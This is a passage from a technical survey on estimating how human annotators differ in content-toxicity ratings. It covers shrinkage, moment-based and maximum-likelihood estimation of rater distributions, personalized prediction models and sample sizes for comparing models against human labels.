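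Shrinkage reduces error substantially when each person has given few ratings. At ρ = 0.1 and a group average of 0.3, the raw average of a person's five ratings has a typical error of 0.19. Guessing 0.3 for everyone is more accurate, with a typical error of 0.14, and the shrunken estimate is more accurate still, with a typical error of 0.12.

### Why neither histogram is right

It is tempting to estimate every annotator's tendency and plot a histogram. A histogram of raw averages is too wide, because its variance is the real variance plus the noise. A histogram of shrunken averages is too narrow. Shrinking multiplies every deviation from the group average by the reliability, which removes more variance than the noise had added. In the example, the true standard deviation of the tendencies is 0.145:

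| Ratings each (R) | Standard deviation of raw averages | Standard deviation of shrunken averages |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

With five ratings per person, the raw histogram would show far too many very strict and very lenient people, and the shrunken one would show almost none.

*Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) gives an extreme example with coins. Suppose a large number of coins are each tossed twice, and a quarter land heads twice, a quarter land tails twice and half land once on each side. Nearly all of the coins must be fair, including those that landed heads twice, because if the coins had different chances of landing heads, matching pairs would be more common than mixed ones. The raw averages of 0, 0.5 and 1 make the coins look much more varied than they are.

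A compromise is to multiply the deviations by the square root of the reliability, which gives the estimates the correct variance. This is the idea behind constrained Bayes estimation, which Louis introduced in 1984 and Ghosh generalized in 1992. *Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology* (2011) warns that the method matches only the mean and variance, so it can describe a skewed population badly.

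The best estimate also depends on what it is used for. Lee separates three goals: estimating individual values, ranking them and describing their distribution. Shrunken averages estimate individual values with the smallest squared error. Shrinkage can also change the ranking when annotators have rated different numbers of comments. An annotator who called two out of two comments toxic has a higher raw average than one who called 14 out of 20 toxic (1.0 against 0.7), but a lower shrunken average (0.43 against 0.58).

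Unequal workloads also waste ratings. If half the annotators give two ratings and half give 38, the mean reliability at ρ = 0.1 is 0.50, compared with 0.69 if everyone gives 20. Lee recommends reporting how reliability varies between sites as well as its average, since this variation can differ greatly between two trials with the same average.

### What R ratings each can determine

Researchers can estimate the distribution of tendencies directly, without estimating each person's tendency, but the data contain limited detail.

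An annotator with tendency p calls exactly k of R comments toxic with probability

C(R, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)^(R − k),

where C(R, k) is the number of ways to choose k comments out of R. Multiplied out, this is a sum of powers of p, none higher than p^R. The expected share of annotators with k "toxic" answers therefore depends only on the population averages of p, p² and so on up to p^R. These averages are the first R moments of the distribution. Two populations with the same first R moments produce the same data, however many people take part.

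Here are two invented populations. In the two-camp population, half the people have a tendency of 0.25 and half have 0.75. In the three-group population, one eighth never call a comment toxic, three quarters call half of all comments toxic and one eighth call every comment toxic. The averages of p, p² and p³ are the same in both (0.5, 0.3125 and 0.21875). With three ratings each, 21.9% of annotators in either population answer "toxic" three times, 28.1% twice, 28.1% once and 21.9% never. A fourth rating separates them, because the average of p⁴ is 0.160 in the two-camp population and 0.172 in the three-group one:

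| "Toxic" answers out of four | Two-camp population | Three-group population |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16.0% | 17.2% |
| 3 | 23.4% | 18.8% |
| 2 | 21.1% | 28.1% |
| 1 | 23.4% | 18.8% |
| 0 | 16.0% | 17.2% |

The clearest difference is in the share of annotators who split evenly. About 150 annotators are enough to detect it at two standard errors, but with three ratings each, even a million annotators would not be enough.

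With enough people, three ratings per person determine the exact mean and variance of people's tendencies to call comments toxic. But the share of people who call every comment toxic could still be anything from 0 to 12.5%. A study that needs that share should report the whole range that fits its data.

If the variance is all that matters, two ratings per person are enough in principle, and Kania, Wasserman and Balakrishnan (2025), in *Testing Random Effects for Binomial Data*, prove that two are also enough to test whether people differ at all. They are not the best use of a budget, though. For normally distributed ratings, a standard formula for the standard error of an estimate of ρ from B ratings is roughly

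(1 − ρ) × (1 + (R − 1)ρ) × √(2 / ((R − 1)B)).

The standard error is smallest when R = 1 + 1/ρ. With 10,000 ratings in total and ρ = 0.1, it is about 0.014 with two ratings per person, 0.008 with eleven and 0.014 again with a hundred. A study of how much people differ should therefore collect more ratings from each annotator than a study of the population average.

### Estimating the distribution directly

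The moment limit is an old result from educational testing. Lord (1967), in *Estimating True-Score Distributions in Psychological Testing (an Empirical Bayes Estimation Problem)*, studied how pupils' true scores were distributed when each pupil had answered only a limited number of questions. He showed that a test with n questions determines only the first n moments of that distribution, even with infinitely many pupils.

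Lord addressed this by assuming that the true distribution is smooth. Two smooth distributions that share 15 or more moments can't differ much, because a single polynomial fits both closely. This rules out populations like the two above, which consist of a few isolated spikes. The assumption is reasonable if strictness varies gradually from person to person, but risky if people fall into separate groups.

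Sampling noise remains a problem even with enough questions. Lord tried to find a distribution that exactly reproduced the scores of 3,135 people on a 15-question test. The scores formed a fairly smooth curve, but the estimated distribution swung wildly and included negative frequencies, because small chance fluctuations in the scores became huge ones in the estimate.

#### Matching the moments

Tian and colleagues avoid negative frequencies by searching only among genuine distributions. Their method first estimates the moments. For the second moment, the average of p², it calculates the fraction of each annotator's pairs of ratings in which both are "toxic". An annotator with three "toxic" answers out of five has ten pairs, three of them "toxic" twice, and contributes 0.3. Averaging these fractions over annotators gives an unbiased estimate. Triples give the third moment in the same way,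 and so on up to the R-th.

The second step divides the range from 0 to 1 into a fine grid of possible tendencies. A linear program, a standard kind of optimization, then finds the share of the population at each grid point that brings the distribution's moments as close as possible to the estimates. The shares can't be negative and must add up to 1. In practice, Tian and colleagues give less weight to moments that the data estimate poorly, and they sometimes average the results from several random subsamples.

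The error measure is earth mover's distance, the average distance that people's tendencies would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The two-camp and three-group populations are 0.25 apart because each person's tendency would have to move by exactly 0.25.

Raw averages do badly on this measure. If everyone's tendency is 0.5 and each person gives ten ratings, the histogram of raw averages is off by 0.12, and recruiting more people doesn't reduce that error. In general, the error falls only as 1/√R, where R is the number of ratings per person, so halving it takes four times as many ratings from each person. With enough annotators, the guaranteed bound on the error of moment matching falls as 1/R, so doubling the ratings per person halves the bound.

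The rate is faster because two distributions with the same first R moments also give the same average for any polynomial in p of degree R. The earth mover's distance between them is the largest difference between their averages for any function whose slope never exceeds 1. Every such function is within π/(2R) of some polynomial of degree R, so the two distributions are at most π/R apart. No method can improve on the 1/R rate in the worst case. Tian and colleagues show that some pairs of distributions share their first R moments but are more than 1/(2R) apart, so any estimate must be off by more than 1/(4R) for at least one distribution in such a pair.

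#### Maximum likelihood

Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, choose the distribution that makes the observed counts most probable. This is equivalent to minimizing the KL divergence between the observed and predicted shares of annotators who gave 0, 1, 2 and so on up to R "toxic" answers. The calculation can use the same grid and doesn't require choosing how much weight to give each moment.

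Like moment matching, maximum likelihood has an error of order 1/R when there are many annotators, where R is the number of ratings per annotator. Maximum likelihood works better than moment matching when R is large relative to the number of annotators, A. High moments are then very noisy, which can make moment matching very inaccurate. The error of maximum likelihood falls as 1/√(R log A), slightly faster than the error of raw averages.

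#### How many annotators are enough

The guarantee for maximum likelihood has a second term, which grows as 2^R × R/√A. A study that goes from five ratings per annotator to ten needs about 4,000 times as many annotators to keep this term constant. Extra ratings don't make the estimate worse, but the full benefit of the 1/R rate depends on a pool that grows exponentially with R.

These guarantees are too pessimistic to use for planning. With five ratings per person, the first term in the bound by Tian and colleagues is π/5, or about 0.63, which is larger than the maximum error of 0.5 from simply guessing that everyone has a tendency of 0.5. The second term falls below 0.1 at 95% confidence only with more than two billion annotators.

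Simulations are more encouraging. Vinayak and colleagues simulated a million people from four populations: one spike, three equal spikes, a bell curve and an even spread. With 2 to 12 observations per person, maximum likelihood was much more accurate than raw averages. Tian and colleagues got good results from moment matching with 10,000 and 100,000 people.

Smaller pools leave a lot of doubt about the shape of the distribution. Lord simulated eight groups of 1,000 pupils, all drawn from the same smooth population, taking a 24-question test. His eight estimates differed substantially, although each fitted its own group's scores well. He recommended using more than 10,000 people. Even with about 20,000 pupils per group, a bell curve and a distribution with a quite different shape both fitted the scores from one real test acceptably.

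### Tests on real data

Flight delays provide the best check, because the true distribution is almost known. Tian and colleagues took 25,156 flights, each with at least 50 records, and defined a flight's tendency as its probability of leaving at least 15 minutes late. When they gave their method only six or ten records per flight, the estimated distribution very closely matched the one from the full records.

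The two methods gave different answers on a second dataset, which records the party that won each of about 3,100 US counties in the eight presidential elections from 1976 to 2004. A county's tendency is its probability of voting Republican. Maximum likelihood produced three clusters: counties that always vote Democratic, counties that always vote Republican, and swing counties. Moment matching produced a more gradual spread. Vinayak and colleagues report that both estimates fit the first eight moments extremely well, and they conclude that choosing between them requires outside information, such as a reason to expect a smooth distribution.

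Kania and colleagues compared the methods by fitting each one to a random half of the counties and testing it on the other half. Most of their tests rejected moment matching and raw averages, but none rejected maximum likelihood at the 5% level. They conclude that maximum likelihood fits better.

This supports the three clusters less strongly than it seems to. Eight votes per county give information only about the first eight moments, so two estimates with the same first eight moments would either both pass or both fail. The moment-matching estimate must have missed the moments by a small but detectable amount. Other distributions with moments very close to those of the maximum-likelihood estimate might also pass, including some without three clear clusters.

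Maximum likelihood also tends to produce clusters. Because of sampling noise, the observed counts often don't match the average counts that any population would produce. The estimate is then the distribution whose average counts come closest to the observed ones, and it has only a few spikes. Spikes in an estimate from annotation data therefore don't by themselves show that annotators fall into camps. To check, a researcher could simulate data from a smooth distribution with similar moments and see whether the same spikes appear.

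Sometimes only the first two moments matter. Tian and colleagues asked whether a puppy's chance of being male varies between litters, using litters of at least ten from a Norwegian dataset of about 8,000 litters. The average chance was 0.497 and the average of its square was 0.249, so the variance was only about 0.002. Given the amount of data, they judged this indistinguishable from no variation. An equally small variance among annotators would mean that the platform has no strict or lenient groups worth looking for.

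### When the assumptions fail

All of these methods rely on the binomial formula, which holds only if each annotator rates randomly chosen items, has a stable tendency, and answers each item independently of the others. They also require the number of ratings a person gives to be unrelated to that person's tendency.

#### Annotators who choose their items

Suppose every annotator would call 30% of all comments toxic, including 50% of those in political threads and 10% of those in recipe threads. If half the annotators choose political threads and half choose recipe threads, an analyst using the methods would find two sharply different groups of people, although they differ only in what they chose to read. Annotators who skip unpleasant comments look lenient for the same reason. Where random assignment is impossible, the analyst has to compare people on items they have in common, or model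 the items as well as the annotators.

Giving everyone the same R items causes the opposite problem. Suppose half the items are obviously toxic and half are obviously harmless, so everyone gives exactly R/2 "toxic" answers. The binomial formula still predicts chance variation between annotators with the same tendency. It therefore attributes too much of the observed variation to noise and underestimates how much people differ. Lord's tests had this structure, and he used a modified formula, the compound binomial, that allows for questions of different difficulty.

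#### Moods and streaks

Here too, a mood that lasts a whole sitting looks like a lasting difference between annotators. Collecting each annotator's ratings over several days makes the two easier to separate.

Even a mild habit of repeating the previous answer can look like a difference between people. Suppose everyone has a 0.5 tendency to answer "toxic" and gives two ratings. If annotators repeat their first answer 20% of the time and answer afresh otherwise, 30% of them will answer "toxic" twice, instead of 25%. The estimated variance is then 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05, a standard deviation of 0.22, when the true value is zero. Annotators who try to balance their answers make the estimate too low.

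Careless annotators especially distort the ends of the distribution. Lord discarded two sets of scores because far more pupils scored zero than scored one, which made little sense on a multiple-choice test where guessing alone earns some marks. Many of those pupils had probably never attempted the questions.

#### Prolific annotators

On an open platform, people decide how many ratings to give. *Estimating the Wasserstein barycenter of one-dimensional distributions under sparse sampling* (2026), a theoretical study of the same kind of estimation, allows the number of observations to vary from unit to unit, but assumes that the tendencies follow the same distribution regardless of that number.

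Suppose 900 people with a tendency of 0.2 give three ratings each, and 100 people with a tendency of 0.5 give 50 each. The average person's tendency is 0.23. Pooling all the ratings gives 0.39, because the prolific minority supplies most of them. If the analyst keeps only people with at least ten ratings, to get a more detailed distribution, the average becomes 0.5.

Using different people for different moments can even produce impossible results. In a study of how consistently two basketball players shoot, Tian and colleagues estimated each moment from all the games with enough shots. For the annotators above, this approach would estimate the first three moments from everyone and the fourth from the prolific minority alone, giving a third moment of 0.020 and a fourth of 0.063. No distribution of probabilities has such moments, since p⁴ can't be larger than p³.

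Collecting the same number of ratings from each person avoids the problem, provided few people drop out early. If workloads have already varied, the analyst can estimate the mean and variance separately for light and heavy contributors. If the estimates clearly differ, the heavy contributors don't represent the rest, however many ratings they have given.

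## Predicting one annotator's judgements from a few ratings

A personal content filter predicts how one reader would rate a comment they haven't rated yet. In the small table at the start, Ann called comments 1 and 2 toxic and did not rate comment 4, which one of its three annotators called toxic. Comment 4's average is 0.33, Ann's average is 1 and the average of the whole table is 0.58. Ann's average is 0.42 above the table's, so a simple guess for her rating of comment 4 is 0.33 + 0.42 = 0.75. But with two ratings from Ann and ρ = 0.1, shrinkage reduces the 0.42 to 0.08, and the guess becomes 0.41.

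With so little evidence about Ann herself, a model has to rely mostly on the text of the comment and on other people's ratings.

### How models fill the empty cell

#### A separate output for each annotator

An influential 2022 design by Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran starts with a language model such as BERT, which converts a comment into a list of 768 numbers. Each annotator has their own small output layer, called a head, which turns those numbers into a label. During training, every rating adjusts both the head of the person who gave it and the language model that all the heads share.

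Ann benefits from everyone's ratings through the shared language model, but only her own ratings train her head. That head has at least 769 adjustable weights, and two ratings can't determine them. An annotator who has given no ratings has an untrained head, so the best available prediction is the average of the other heads' predictions.

Later results for this design are mixed. *iLab at SemEval-2023 Task 11 Le-Wi-Di* (2023), an entry in a contest on learning from disagreement, used separate heads and did not beat an ordinary BERT model, though the team pointed out that the contest scored overall levels of disagreement, not predictions for individuals. *Corpus Considerations for Annotator Modeling and Scaling* (Sarumi, Neuendorf and colleagues, 2024) scored individual predictions on seven datasets. Separate heads did worse than a text-only model on three of them, and worse on all seven than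 a simpler method that adds one learned token per annotator to the text.

#### A learned vector for each annotator

That token is an annotator vector, a list of numbers that represents one person. All annotators share one output layer, and each person's vector shifts the layer's predictions towards that person's habits.

*You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested two ways to represent an annotator as a vector. In the first, the model learns a separate vector for each annotator. In the second, it learns a vector for each possible label, then averages the vectors of the labels the annotator has given. Everyone's ratings help train the label vectors, so even an annotator with two ratings has a usable, though noisy, average. In both cases the model calculates from the text how much weight to give the annotator's vector.

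In one example, four people rated the sentiment of a sentence about age discrimination as −1, 0, −2 and −2. A model using only the text predicted −1 for all four. Adding both kinds of vector changed its predictions to −1, 0, −1 and −2.

The table shows the percentage of correct predictions with BERT, using the best result from either vector alone or both together. The last two columns come from a separate test on annotators who were not in the training data.

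| Task | Ratings per annotator | Text only | With vectors | New people, text only | New people, with vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 41 | 47.1 | 64.6 | 43.9 | 40.8 |
| Emotions | 2,361 | 63.0 | 70.0 | 62.9 | 62.0 |
| Which text is funnier | 133 | 54.3 | 58.2 | 54.3 | 53.5 |
| Language inference | 24 | 40.8 | 44.4 | 40.8 | 40.8 |
| Offensive tweets | 60 | 75.1 | 76.7 | 74.9 | 74.2 |

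The vectors never improve predictions for new annotators, and on sentiment they make predictions worse. For known annotators, the gain doesn't depend consistently on the number of ratings. It is largest on sentiment, with 41 ratings each, perhaps because people use a five-point scale in different ways and a few dozen ratings are enough to show how.

Sarumi and colleagues also built vectors directly from each person's past ratings, by averaging the texts the person had labeled positive and, separately, those labeled negative. On most datasets, adding these vectors did no better than using the text alone. They helped most on a set of moral judgements from Reddit, which had the fewest ratings per person (about 47). There they raised the F1 score from 53.3 to 58.6 out of 100, and adding the learned token raised it to 60.4.

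#### Matrix factorization

Matrix factorization, a common method in film recommendation, fits the model that Cao and colleagues used, in which a rating is the sum of a comment's attributes, each multiplied by the annotator's sensitivity to it. Neural collaborative filtering replaces the sum with a small neural network. Both methods estimate a comment's attributes from everyone who rated it, but Ann's sensitivities only from her own ratings. Two ratings are too few to determine her sensitivities, so the estimates depend heavily on the method's rule for pulling uncertain values towards typical ones. If a person has rated nothing, the prediction is roughly the comment's average. Predicting ratings for a comment that nobody has rated requires a model that also reads the text.

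These methods work best when people have rated the same comments. Two people who each rate R of N comments at random have R²/N comments in common on average. If each rates 20 out of 10,000, that average is 0.04, so about one pair in 25 shares any comment.

#### Language models that read past ratings

The newest approach gives a language model a prompt containing a person's past ratings, followed by the new item. Two systems in LeWiDi-2025, the third contest on learning with disagreements, worked this way. In the contest, 15 teams submitted predictions for datasets on sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and language inference (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*). One task was to predict each item's label distribution, and the other was to predict each annotator's label.

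To build the Opt-ICL system, Sorensen and Choi first trained a language model on more than 40 datasets with a lot of disagreement. They then tuned the model on each contest dataset, using prompts containing individual annotators' ratings and details such as age and gender. To predict an annotator's rating, they put as many of that person's past ratings into the prompt as would fit. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) put ten past ratings per person into the prompt and compared ways to choose them. Both teams added up their individual predictions to get label distributions, and Ignatev and colleagues report that theirs were competitive.

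During training, these models learn from other people's ratings how one judgement by a person tends to go with another. They have no weights reserved for any one annotator. Two past ratings from an annotator make a short prompt. With no past ratings, the model predicts the judgement of a typical reader, or of a typical reader of the annotator's age and gender.

Systems can also predict distributions well without predicting individual annotators' ratings. The team that ranked first on the distribution of irony labels entered only that task, using XLM-R, an older and smaller kind of language model. The contest also provides little evidence about people with very few ratings, because the average annotator had given 37 in the sarcasm data, 186 in the irony data and roughly 500 in the other two datasets.

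### How a good average can hide a dissenter

Suppose ten people rate ten comments. Six are threats, which everyone calls toxic. The other four are jokes about religion, which Ann calls toxic and the other nine people call harmless. A text-only model that predicts 100% "toxic" for the threats and 10% for the jokes gets every label distribution exactly right. When it predicts individual ratings, it has to give the more likely answer for everyone, so it is wrong only about Ann's four ratings of the jokes. A second model gets all of Ann's ratings right but also makes four mistakes, all about the other nine people.

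| Ratings | Text-only model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 96% correct | 96% correct |
| The other nine people's 90 | 100% | 96% |
| Ann's 10 | 60% | 100% |
| Ann's 4 on the jokes | 0% | 100% |

The two models are indistinguishable by overall score, but the text-only model is useless to Ann on the only comments where she needs a personal filter.

Something similar happens in real data. Sarumi and colleagues tested models on tweets about Brexit that six people had labeled for hate speech. A text-only model had the best F1 score for the majority label, 72.7 against 72.2 for the model with annotator tokens, but it was nine points behind that model for individual labels (68.6 against 77.6). The individual task in LeWiDi-2025 comes closer to what Ann needs, but its score averages the errors over all the annotators of an item and then over all items, so a few dissenters have little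 influence on it. A study of personal prediction should also report accuracy for each annotator, and separately for ratings that differ from the majority.

### Does it help to have more ratings from a person?

Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, examined which people current methods predict badly. They collected 46 English datasets with yes-or-no or scale ratings, on subjects such as hate speech, emotions, humor and politeness, and cut each to at most 10,000 texts and 500 annotators. They tested 15 algorithms from six families: simple averages, matrix factorization, neural collaborative filtering, separate heads, a related design with a small network per annotator, and a general-purpose model for tables. They left out large language models because these cost too much and showed no advantage in early trials.

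Each algorithm trained on about 95% of the ratings, including at least one from every annotator, and predicted the rest. Lowmanstone and colleagues measured each annotator's error as the average squared error divided by the square of the scale's range, so it runs from 0 to 1. They used a regression to relate this error to the annotator's disagreement and sparsity. Disagreement is the average share of other annotators who gave a different answer to the same text. Sparsity is the share of texts that the annotator did not rate. The regression compared annotators only within the same dataset and algorithm, and it controlled for each annotator's number of test ratings.

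| Change in the annotator | Change in error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation more disagreement | +0.025 | 0.016 to 0.033 |
| One standard deviation more sparsity | +0.001 | −0.001 to 0.003 |

If an algorithm gives yes-or-no answers, 0.025 means 2.5 more mistakes per 100 ratings. The link with disagreement persisted when the researchers resampled the data sources and when they left out each family of algorithms in turn. They detected no link with sparsity.

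Prediction error can be higher for dissenters for two reasons. Someone who reliably disagrees with the majority is easy to predict once a model has learned this, so a high error for that person is a failure of the model. Someone who clicks at random also disagrees with others a lot, but no model can correctly predict that person's yes-or-no answers more than half the time. The disagreement score doesn't distinguish these two kinds of annotator, and only repeat ratings of the same items by the same person would.

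The missing effect of sparsity is more surprising, and it has several possible explanations.

#### Individual data may hardly matter

For people who have already given many ratings, a tiny effect is what theory predicts. Take comments that 30% of people would call toxic. A model that knows this share but nothing about the annotator has a squared error of 0.21. If the model can also use the person's general tendency, and ρ is 0.1, the error falls as follows:

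| Ratings from the person | Squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.210 |
| 2 | 0.206 |
| 20 | 0.196 |
| 100 | 0.191 |
| No limit | 0.189 |

Going from 20 to 100 ratings lowers the error by only 0.005. At ρ = 0.3, the first 20 ratings lower it by 0.056 instead of 0.014, but the next 80 again lower it by only about 0.005.

Most of the evidence in the 46 datasets comes from people with at least dozens of ratings. In 20 of the datasets, the average annotator has fewer than five ratings, but these datasets are small and contain only about 8% of all the ratings. Lowmanstone and colleagues also weighted each person in proportion to their number of test ratings. Someone with 200 ratings has about ten in the test set and counts ten times as much as someone with 20, while most people with two ratings have none in the test set and don't count at all. In another eight datasets, every annotator rated essentially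 every text, so differences in sparsity arise only from how the ratings happened to be split between the training and test sets, which pulls the estimate towards zero.

The result is therefore good evidence that collecting more ratings from already prolific annotators does little to improve predictions of their judgements, but weak evidence about the difference between two ratings and 50. Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that people who withhold data are unlikely to get much worse predictions, though they add that a correlational study can't confirm this. The study hardly tests that suggestion for people who would otherwise have given only a handful of ratings.

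#### The models may fail to use it

A model that ignores who the annotator is can't improve when that person rates more. Two of the 15 algorithms ignore the annotator because they predict the average for the text or for the whole dataset. On some datasets, the average for the text beat all the other algorithms, so the more elaborate methods had learned nothing useful about individuals. But most families of algorithms did better than simple averages overall, and leaving out the averages did not change the result for sparsity.

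Some methods also fall back on crude rules for people with very few ratings. The general-purpose table model can't run when a person has only one training rating, so Lowmanstone and colleagues predicted that same rating for every other text. Someone whose only training rating was "toxic" would therefore be predicted to rate every other text as toxic.

#### The comparison may hide the effect

Annotators who rate many items may differ from those who rate few. If they work faster and less carefully, the extra noise in their ratings could cancel the benefit of the extra data.

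A dataset of emotion ratings for 5,207 video clips shows how misleading such a comparison can be. For *QuMAB*, Zhang, Lian and colleagues (2025) collected about 1,000 ratings from each of ten people and about 5,200 from each of three others. Their model predicted the ratings of the ten with 92% to 95% accuracy, but those of the other three with only 59%, 61% and 40% accuracy, despite having five times as much data on each. The extra ratings are very unlikely to have made those three people less predictable. They may have been less consistent, or the clips that only they rated may have been harder.

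### Experiments that remove ratings

Removing ratings at random avoids this problem because the annotators stay the same. The model in *QuMAB* gives each annotator a vector and lets the vectors influence one another, so what it learns about one annotator can inform its predictions for others with similar habits. When Zhang and colleagues removed 40% of all ratings, the model's accuracy fell by an average of 20.4% of its original value, compared with 27.4% for the best competing method.

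*SimLabel* (Zhang, Lian and colleagues, 2026) goes further by filling in the missing ratings. For each one, the method averages the model's predictions for the other annotators, giving more weight to those who usually agree with the annotator whose rating is missing. The model then trains on this average as a soft label. If the average favors one answer strongly enough, the method enters that answer in the table as though the annotator had given it, and recalculates how similar the annotators are to one another.

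The next table shows the same base model's accuracy on AMER2 (a newer set of 2,311 clips), the older AMER clips, and 4,300 street photographs that ten people rated for happiness.

| Dataset | Ratings per annotator | All ratings | 40% removed | 40% removed, gaps filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMER2 | 201 to 557 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| AMER | about 1,000 or 5,200 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Street photographs | 4,300 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

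These large losses could come from having fewer ratings by the person being predicted or fewer ratings by everyone else, because removing 40% of everyone's ratings also removes 40% of the data from which the shared parts of the model learn. One AMER2 annotator helps separate the two effects. This person gave only 201 ratings, compared with an average of about 520 for the others, but the model predicted their ratings with an accuracy of 0.87, slightly above the average of 0.86 for all ten annotators. After the removal, most of the others still had more than 300 ratings each, but average accuracy fell to 0.68. Unless the person with 201 ratings was unusually easy to predict, most of the loss must come from the missing ratings of other people.

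Filling the gaps recovered 0.07 of the 0.18 lost on AMER2, but the method depends on annotators having rated the same clips. The person with 201 ratings shares about 45 clips with a typical colleague, enough for a rough measure of similarity, whereas members of a large crowd often share none. With eight possible emotions, the method also fills a gap only if the average puts about 87% or more on one answer, so if a person disagrees where everyone else is unanimous, it would fill in the others' answer instead of theirs.

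Sarumi and colleagues varied the number of annotators and the number of ratings from each separately, in about 3,000 trials on parts of their seven datasets. They measured each method's improvement over a text-only model, which removes some of the benefit of having more text to learn from. When they held the number of annotators fixed, the improvement correlated at 0.47 with the number of ratings per annotator. On most datasets, the improvement leveled off after a couple of hundred ratings each. When they varied the number of annotators, its correlation with the improvement was only 0.16 in pools of up to 18 people, and they found no correlation in larger pools. Part of the 0.47 may reflect differences between the datasets, since they combined trials from all seven.

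A plateau beyond a couple of hundred ratings is consistent with the near-zero effect in the 46 datasets, where prolific annotators have most of the weight. Most likely, a person's own ratings help a lot at first but little later, and the shared model needs a large total number of ratings in any case. None of these studies removed one person's ratings and kept everyone else's, which would be the cleanest test.

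### Can group membership replace missing ratings?

If Ann has rated nothing but has stated her age and religion, a platform could predict her answers from those of similar people. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) estimates a separate label for each group. It assumes that each group has one true answer to each item. It also assumes that each annotator gives their group's answer with some probability, which measures their reliability, and otherwise follows a personal habit, such as always clicking the same button. In simulations, NUTMEG's reliability scores correlated at 0.81 with the true ones, compared with 0.58 for MACE, an older method that assumes one true answer for everybody.

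Small groups need many ratings per item. Ivey and colleagues simulated two groups that disagreed on 20% of items, with annotators who answered carelessly 10% of the time. The table shows how often NUTMEG found the smaller group's true answer.

| Ratings per item | Group is 10% of annotators | 20% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 62% | 74% | 83% | 91% |
| 5 | 72% | 85% | 92% | 98% |
| 9 | 82% | 93% | 99% | 100% |
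| 15 | 89% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

The groups agreed on 80% of items, so the majority's true answer would be right for the minority 80% of the time. For a group that makes up 10% of annotators, NUTMEG is right less often than that when each item has three or five ratings. With three ratings, 73% of items have none from that group. Separate labels for a small group can therefore be less accurate than labels that ignore groups, unless the study deliberately recruits more of the group's members.

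Ivey and colleagues also trained models on NUTMEG's labels for real data and tested them on people who weren't in the training set. For politeness, the models predicted each group's label distribution better than models trained on a single label per item or on everyone's separate ratings. This was true for groups defined by age, education and gender, but not by race. For offensiveness, they found no significant difference. For example, whether a friendly remark containing a swear word is offensive depended on personal taste that the recorded groups didn't capture. Both tests measured predictions for groups, which is easier than predicting Ann's own judgements.

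Other evidence on individuals is mostly discouraging. In LeWiDi-2025, one team added annotators' traits to a language model and found that nationality and ethnicity helped most, but warned against relying on such traits. In the ten datasets mentioned earlier, recorded traits explained only 1.4% to 10.6% of the variance in ratings.

It is possible to convert such percentages into a number of ratings. If traits explain a share s of the differences between people's general tendencies, they are as informative as

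R = s(1 − ρ) / (ρ(1 − s))

ratings from the person, the number at which reliability equals s. Suppose that these tendencies account for 20% of the variance in ratings, and that traits affect nothing else. Traits that explain 1.4% of all the variance then explain 7% of the differences between people, which is worth about a third of one rating. At 10.6%, they explain 53% of the differences and are worth four or five ratings.

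Traits can be more informative than ratings on particular subjects. Ann's religion may predict her reaction to a joke about it better than her ratings of ten comments about football would. Traits may also be the only personal information available for a newcomer who has rated nothing. But a user's ratings accumulate while her traits stay the same, and a handful of well-chosen ratings will usually reveal more about her than her traits do.

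## Comparing two models when the same annotators rate many items

Suppose a platform has two toxicity models and wants to keep the one whose judgments are closer to people's. It collects human ratings of some test comments, and model A agrees with them more often than model B. A's lead could be due to luck in the choice of comments or annotators. The result is worth acting on only if a second study, with new comments and new annotators, would probably favor A too.

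The usual safeguard is a p-value, the probability that two equally good models would differ at least this much by chance. Researchers conventionally call a difference significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

### A simulated contest

To find out which study designs pick the better model, one has to know which model is better, and to have far more ratings than real datasets contain. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita and colleagues got around both problems by simulation. For each item, their simulator draws a label distribution β, using a statistical model fitted to a real dataset, and then draws K human ratings from β. Model A's K responses also come from β, so A matches human opinion perfectly apart from chance. Model B's K responses come from the mixture

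γ = (1 − ε)β + εϱ,

where ϱ is a random label distribution drawn separately for that item. With ε = 0.3, B answers as people do 70% of the time and follows the random distribution the other 30%.

The simulator also creates pairs of equally good models, in which every response has an even chance of coming from β or γ. The p-value is the fraction of 1,000 simulated datasets in which the difference between two such models exceeds the difference between A and B. Wein, Homan and colleagues (2023) had developed this method for numerical ratings in *Follow the leader(board) with confidence*, with 1,000 items and five ratings each.

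Pandita and colleagues tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings, with up to 500 ratings per item, and scored the models on four metrics. Accuracy is how often a model's most common label matches the annotators'. Total variation is the sum of the absolute differences between the model's label shares and the human ones. "Wins" is the number of items on which one model has the smaller total variation. The fourth metric is KL divergence. The table shows the smallest budget that gave a significant result at ε = 0.3, with the K that gave the lowest p-value at that budget in brackets. "Jobs" is a set of 2,000 tweets about work, about which annotators answered several questions.

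| Dataset | Accuracy | Wins | Total variation | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford toxicity | 2,500 (1) | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) | 1,000 (200) |
| DICES-350 | 1,000 (1) | 1,000 (20) | 500 (80) | 1,000 (300) |
| D3CODE | 2,500 (2) | 2,500 (60) | 1,000 (140) | 1,000 (100) |
| Jobs, question 1 | 250 (1) | 250 (1) | 250 (40) | 250 (1) |
| Jobs, question 3 | 500 (100) | 500 (80) | 250 (240) | 500 (500) |

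On every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough for at least one metric. Accuracy usually did best with one or two ratings per item, and total variation with 40 or more. Korn and Welty (2026) use these results in *Building better AI benchmarks* to recommend adding items to measure agreement with the majority, and adding annotators per item, often more than ten, to measure agreement with the range of opinion.

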